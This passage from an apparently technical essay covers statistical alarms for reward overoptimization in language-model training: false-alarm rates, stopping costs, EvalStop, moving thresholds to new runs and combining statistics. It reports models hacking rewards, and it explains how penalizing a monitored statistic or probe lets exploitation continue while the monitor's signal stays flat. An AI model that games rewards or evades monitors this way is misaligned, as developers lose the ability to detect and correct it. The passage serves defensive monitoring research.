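A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The first alarm doubles those odds, and the second multiplies them by 16. Raising the catch rate helps much less than lowering the false-alarm rate. Even if an alarm caught every overoptimizing run, only 12% of its warnings would be correct if it also went off in 40% of healthy runs. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) likewise concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that detects intruders in computer systems.

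A high base rate can make a poor detector look good. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) tested a monitor that flags prompts describing a hack. On one task, it flagged 30 of the 56 prompts that rarely led to hacking, a false-positive rate of 54%. Yet 95% of the prompts it flagged led to hacking at least a fifth of the time, because nearly all the prompts in the set did. On another task, the false-positive rate was only 5%, but almost the same share of flagged prompts, 94%, led to hacking that often. If only 5% of the prompts in the first task had led to hacking, about 9% of the monitor's flags would have been correct.

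Experiments on reward hacking usually have high base rates by design. Hacking occurred in six of the eight CHERRL settings and in seven of the ten seeds in *HackTrace*. The share of alarms that are correct in such experiments is therefore a poor guide to ordinary training, and a developer needs the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

### When stopping costs less than continuing

Whether 9.5% or 46% is good enough depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the run is overoptimizing, $G$ the net gain from continuing a healthy run, and $L$ the net loss from continuing an overoptimizing one. Stopping has the lower expected cost if

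$$p\,L > (1-p)\,G, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

This is an instance of the rule that Elkan (2001) gives in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for any decision between two classes. It can be right to act on the less likely possibility, as in Elkan's example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

With invented values of $G = 30$ and $L = 60$, the developer should stop if $p$ exceeds one third, so the second alarm justifies stopping and the first does not. But $L$ varies widely between projects. A team that saves checkpoints and tests them properly before release loses little more than the compute. If $L$ is then 10, $p$ must exceed 75%, and neither alarm justifies stopping. If nobody will catch the flaw before release and $L$ is 400, the threshold is 7%, and even the first alarm justifies stopping.

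Elkan warns that people often measure different costs from different baselines. Here the natural baseline is stopping now and keeping the current checkpoint, which makes the value of stopping zero in both cases. Suppose the remaining compute costs 20, and $G$ and $L$ already include it. A developer who also credits stopping with saving 20 counts the compute twice, which lowers the limit from 33% to 11%.

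### Evaluating before stopping

The developer can also respond to an alarm by evaluating the current checkpoint and stopping the run only if quality has fallen. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary evaluation instead of ending a healthy run. The results below compare this policy with training all 1,000 runs to the end, assuming that each evaluation costs 4 and is always correct.

| Response | False-alarm rate of 40% | False-alarm rate of 5% |
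|---|---|---|
| Stop at every alarm | −9,000 | +975 |
| Evaluate at every alarm | +720 | +2,050 |
| Ignore alarms and evaluate every run once | −1,000 | −1,000 |

Using the weak alarm to stop runs does far more harm than good, but using it to trigger evaluations gives a small net gain. That gain shrinks to about 200 if the chart restarts after each false alarm, because it will then go off about 510 times in the healthy runs instead of 380.

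The probability of overoptimization is 5% before the weak alarm is checked, 9.5% if it goes off, and 1.7% if it stays silent. The alarm is therefore useful only when an evaluation costs between 1.7% and 9.5% of $L$. Below that range, the developer should evaluate every run whether or not the alarm goes off, and above it, even an alarm does not justify an evaluation.

Evaluations of agents can take long enough to fall within that range. In Verma's search-agent runs, a full validation took about 68 minutes and a training step about 50 seconds, so one validation took as long as roughly 80 steps. He recommends validating only every 500 to 1,000 steps. With gaps that long, a well-timed alarm could bring the next check forward by hundreds of steps.

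The alarm would be less useful if evaluations needed fewer trials. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested optstop, a tool that ends evaluations early, on public benchmarks. It cut the number of planned trials by between 57% and 97% without affecting the estimated scores. In the invented example, waiting for the weak alarm before evaluating is still better with a 57% cut, but evaluating every run is better with a 97% cut.

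Operators of intrusion-detection systems face the same choice. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every signal is costly, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding when to respond.

Verma's automatic monitor also separates warnings from stops. If only entropy falls below its floor, the monitor saves a checkpoint and warns the developer. It stops the run if entropy is low, the spread of rewards has collapsed and the held-out score is no longer improving. He chose this combination because low entropy also occurred in runs that were still getting better. But the rule is designed for training collapse, so it would not stop a run in which the policy exploits its reward but the spread of rewards has not collapsed. His table of responses includes a case that fits overoptimization better, a jump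 in KL divergence together with a falling held-out score, but his sample code leaves it out.

After an alarm, developers should read the answers that recently gained the most reward rather than only repeat the routine evaluation, because an unknown exploit is likely to be among those answers. A routine test that misses a flaw, as OpenAI's did with sycophancy in GPT-4o, will miss it again if the developer just runs it early.

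### EvalStop, the rule to beat

EvalStop (Zhang et al., ICML 2026) stops a run after $k$ consecutive declines in the evaluation score, with $k = 2$ by default, and keeps the best checkpoint. It uses no internal statistics.

Zhang and colleagues tested EvalStop on a simulated computing platform with 200 fine-tuning jobs, about 80% of them RLHF runs. In 60% of the RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. The table compares EvalStop with a rule that stops every RLHF run at a fixed point and one that stops when the training loss levels off. Precision is the share of stopped runs that were overoptimizing.

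| Rule | Precision | Overoptimizing runs caught | Healthy jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalStop | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed point (50 or 65% of the run) | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Loss plateau | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

A rule that stops every RLHF run stops all the healthy ones, but its rate in the last column is only 64.5%. The simulation evidently counts other kinds of fine-tuning job as healthy too, which lowers the rates. If all of EvalStop's false alarms fell on RLHF runs, it stopped about 2.3% of the healthy RLHF runs, which is still very good.

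Precision also depends on the assumed share of RLHF runs that overoptimize. When Zhang and colleagues lowered that share from 60% to 20% in further simulations, precision fell to 89%. If the share were 5%, with similar catch and false-alarm rates, about two thirds of the stops would be correct. Noisier evaluations lower precision further. When the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 0.05, EvalStop caught 89% of the overoptimizing runs and stopped 7.2% of healthy jobs, or about 11% of healthy RLHF runs. If 5% of RLHF runs overoptimized, only about 30% of those stops would be correct.

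The curves are simulated and tidier than real ones. Healthy runs improve steadily apart from noise, which is independent from one evaluation to the next. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is to replay the rule on public training logs. The only internal statistic they compared it with was the training loss, and they suggest that a classifier using the loss and gradients might do better than their loss rule.

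EvalStop's main weakness is that it reacts only after evaluation scores have fallen. If a run is evaluated at every 15% of its length and peaks at 60%, the second decline appears at 90%. EvalStop caught nearly every overoptimizing run, but it reduced the share of computing time spent after a job's peak only from 34.5% to 26.9%. Stopping every RLHF run halfway reduced that share to 14.9%, but it also cut short every healthy run, so saved compute is a poor measure of an alarm's quality.

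An internal statistic could therefore improve on EvalStop by prompting an earlier evaluation, but that evaluation would have to detect a smaller decline. In the simulation, scores fall by 0.10 to 0.30 between the peak and the end of the run. If the fall is linear, a run that peaks 60% of the way through has lost only 0.025 to 0.075 by the 70% mark. With noise of 0.03 per score, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.042. The developer would have to use more test questions to confirm an alarm, so each false alarm would waste more testing.

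### Carrying a threshold to a new run

All these figures assume that the false-alarm rate measured on past runs still applies to the next run. A change of settings can invalidate that rate even if the model learns in exactly the same way.

For example, suppose a policy's answers have a total entropy of 60 nats. A tokenizer that divides them into 400 tokens gives an average of 0.15 nats per token. One that divides the same text into 600 tokens gives 0.10, which is Verma's warning level, even though the text is equally varied.

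Smaller batches make batch averages noisier, so a fixed threshold produces more false alarms. Suppose an alarm goes off when a batch average exceeds its healthy mean by three standard deviations, which happens by chance about once in 740 steps. If the developer cuts the batch to a quarter of its size and keeps the old threshold, the noise doubles, the threshold is only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the alarm goes off by chance about once in 15 steps. The learning rate changes how fast a statistic drifts, so a slope limit that suits one learning rate may be far too strict or too loose for another.

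The choice of reward can affect whether entropy falls during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares rewards based on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, with a reward that requires an exact match. Entropy declined under the F1 rewards and stayed high under exact match, so an alarm triggered by low entropy could go off in every F1 run and never in an exact-match run. The gradient norm stayed bounded in all nine runs but was lowest under exact match, so the runs would not have shared a gradient-norm baseline either.

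Standardizing a statistic against healthy runs of the same recipe corrects for units and noise. A developer without such runs can compare the statistic with its values in the first steps of the same run. Entropy fell by nearly the same absolute amount in two of Verma's search agents, but this was a 63% drop in the first agent, which stalled, and only a 12% drop in the fifth, which kept improving. A limit on the relative change would have distinguished those two runs, but it cannot correct for a reward that makes entropy change differently in healthy runs.

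*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) gives an encouraging example of a baseline taken from the start of the run, using 15 runs in which models had to identify the features behind a decision. The number of features cited rose above its initial range in the two highlighted hacked runs and in the setting that rewarded only recall, where citing more features also raises the reward. It stayed flat or fell in all the others. The researchers had predicted this padding before training, so they did not pick the statistic after seeing the curves. Answer length did not separate the hacked runs from the rest. But even if all the other runs were healthy, a dozen runs without a false alarm are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate above 20%.

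Monitors that read hidden states also have trouble transferring between models. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) took monitors trained on a base model and tested them on modified versions of it. Most kept working after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, but fine-tuning often made them unreliable. Realigning the new model's activations with the old model's repaired every monitor that needed it, without new labels. A given score can also correspond to different shares of hacking examples in the training data, depending on the model. As Wilhelm and colleagues raised that share, the average score rose fairly steadily in Falcon and Llama but leveled off in Qwen.

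A monitor can transfer to a later version of a model when the exploit is known. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a monitor on a 20-billion-parameter model that did not yet hack. They trained the monitor on synthetic examples of exploits that their coding environment allowed. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, the model hacked frequently. The unchanged monitor flagged every hacked response in a set of 553 and wrongly flagged 14 others, ten of which contained reasoning related to hacking. This tested transfer to changed weights, but not to a new base model or an unfamiliar exploit.

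### Combining several statistics

A developer who watches several statistics has to keep their false alarms from adding up. Factories have the same problem, and Bzik (2024), a statistician who writes about industrial quality control, suggests setting wider alarm limits or merging the measurements into fewer charts. Merging can mask a change in one measurement, so he recommends also keeping the individual charts, with wider limits.

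Requiring agreement is another option. Take three independent statistics, each with a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% per run.

| Rule | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any one statistic | 99% | 27% |
| At least two | 90% | 2.8% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three alarms catches more overoptimization and raises fewer false alarms than relying on any one statistic, but this advantage depends on the alarms being independent. Entropy often falls and KL divergence often rises because the policy is becoming more confident, and both can happen in healthy runs. If all three alarms always went off together, requiring two would leave the false-alarm rate at 10%.

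A developer can avoid guessing at these correlations by treating the whole set as one statistic. The developer then calibrates on whole healthy runs, as for a single series, but uses the largest standardized deviation in any series instead of the highest CUSUM value. Nineteen healthy runs still limit the false-alarm risk to 5%, however many statistics the set contains. However, each additional noisy series tends to raise the threshold for all the others and delay true alarms.

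### Statistics used as penalties

Developers who find a statistic that moves with overoptimization may prefer to penalize it, as EPPO and gradient regularization do. Training then holds the statistic in place, so a steady value no longer shows that overoptimization is absent.

A small invented model makes the problem concrete. Let $h$ be the amount of exploitation, and let $c$ be some other change in the policy that cancels part of its effect on the statistic. The statistic moves by $h - c$, and training maximizes

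$$h - \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 - \tfrac{\eta}{2}(h-c)^2 - \tfrac{\kappa}{2}c^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\kappa$ sets how much the canceling change reduces reward. Without a penalty, exploitation and the statistic's movement both equal 1. With $\eta = 10$, the results depend on $\kappa$.

| Cost of the canceling change | Movement of the statistic | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Too high to use | 0.09 | 0.09 |
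| $\kappa = 1$ | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| $\kappa = 0.1$ | 0.01 | 0.91 |

The statistic moves least in the case with the most exploitation. A hidden-state norm measured before the final normalization could be even worse, because rescaling that state doesn't change the answers and so doesn't reduce the reward.

The effect of a penalty depends heavily on how it enters training. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, show that penalizing an internal score can make answers with bad scores less probable, and can also change the hidden states so that the same answer gets a better score. The second effect occurs only if the trainer differentiates through the score. EPPO subtracts its penalty from the reward, so it relies on the first effect, while gradient regularization differentiates its statistic directly.

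In their reward-hacking experiment, Fel and colleagues penalized the score of a probe that detected hacking. Differentiating through the score suppressed hacking but made the probe substantially worse at detecting it. Fitting a new linear probe to the trained model restored detection, so the model still contained the information. Across their experiments, the original probe stayed largely reliable when the trainer did not differentiate through its score.

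Ustaomeroglu and Qu found the same contrast. After 720 steps with a differentiated penalty, the original alarms no longer detected known hacking responses. When the researchers instead used the monitor to lower the reward, it still detected nearly all such responses. Lowering the reward is not entirely safe either, because the policy can still learn exploits that the monitor does not recognize, as Fel and colleagues note.

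Defenders of penalties can reply that prevention is worth more than warning. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's runs, lowering the reward kept hacking near zero across three seeds, and the models solved more held-out problems honestly than models trained without the monitor. Prevention also comes out ahead under the invented costs used earlier. An alarm that catches 40 of the 50 overoptimizing runs saves at most 2,400, before subtracting the cost of evaluations. A penalty that prevents those 40 failures saves the same amount and adds another 1,200 by turning them into healthy runs worth 30 each.

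This is a good argument for using penalties, but some runs will still fail, and those failures will be harder to find. If penalties lower the share of runs that fail from 5% to 1%, an alarm that catches 80% of failing runs and fires on 5% of healthy ones will be correct only 14% of the times it fires, down from 46%. The remaining failures are also likely to be ones that don't show up in the penalized statistic.

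A reasonable compromise is to penalize some statistics and keep others, which should measure something different, out of the objective. A team that penalizes energy loss gains little independent evidence from the output norm, because that norm is one of the two terms in energy loss. The team also has to avoid optimizing the reserved statistics by hand. If it adjusts the penalty until they look normal, or trains 20 models and keeps the one with the least abnormal readings, it selects for normal readings just as a penalty would.

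Developers can check whether a reserved statistic still works by keeping a set of known hacked and honest answers and passing them through the current policy every few hundred steps. This check applies to statistics computed from individual answers, such as energy loss or a probe's score. If the statistic no longer separates the two groups, developers need to recalibrate or replace it.
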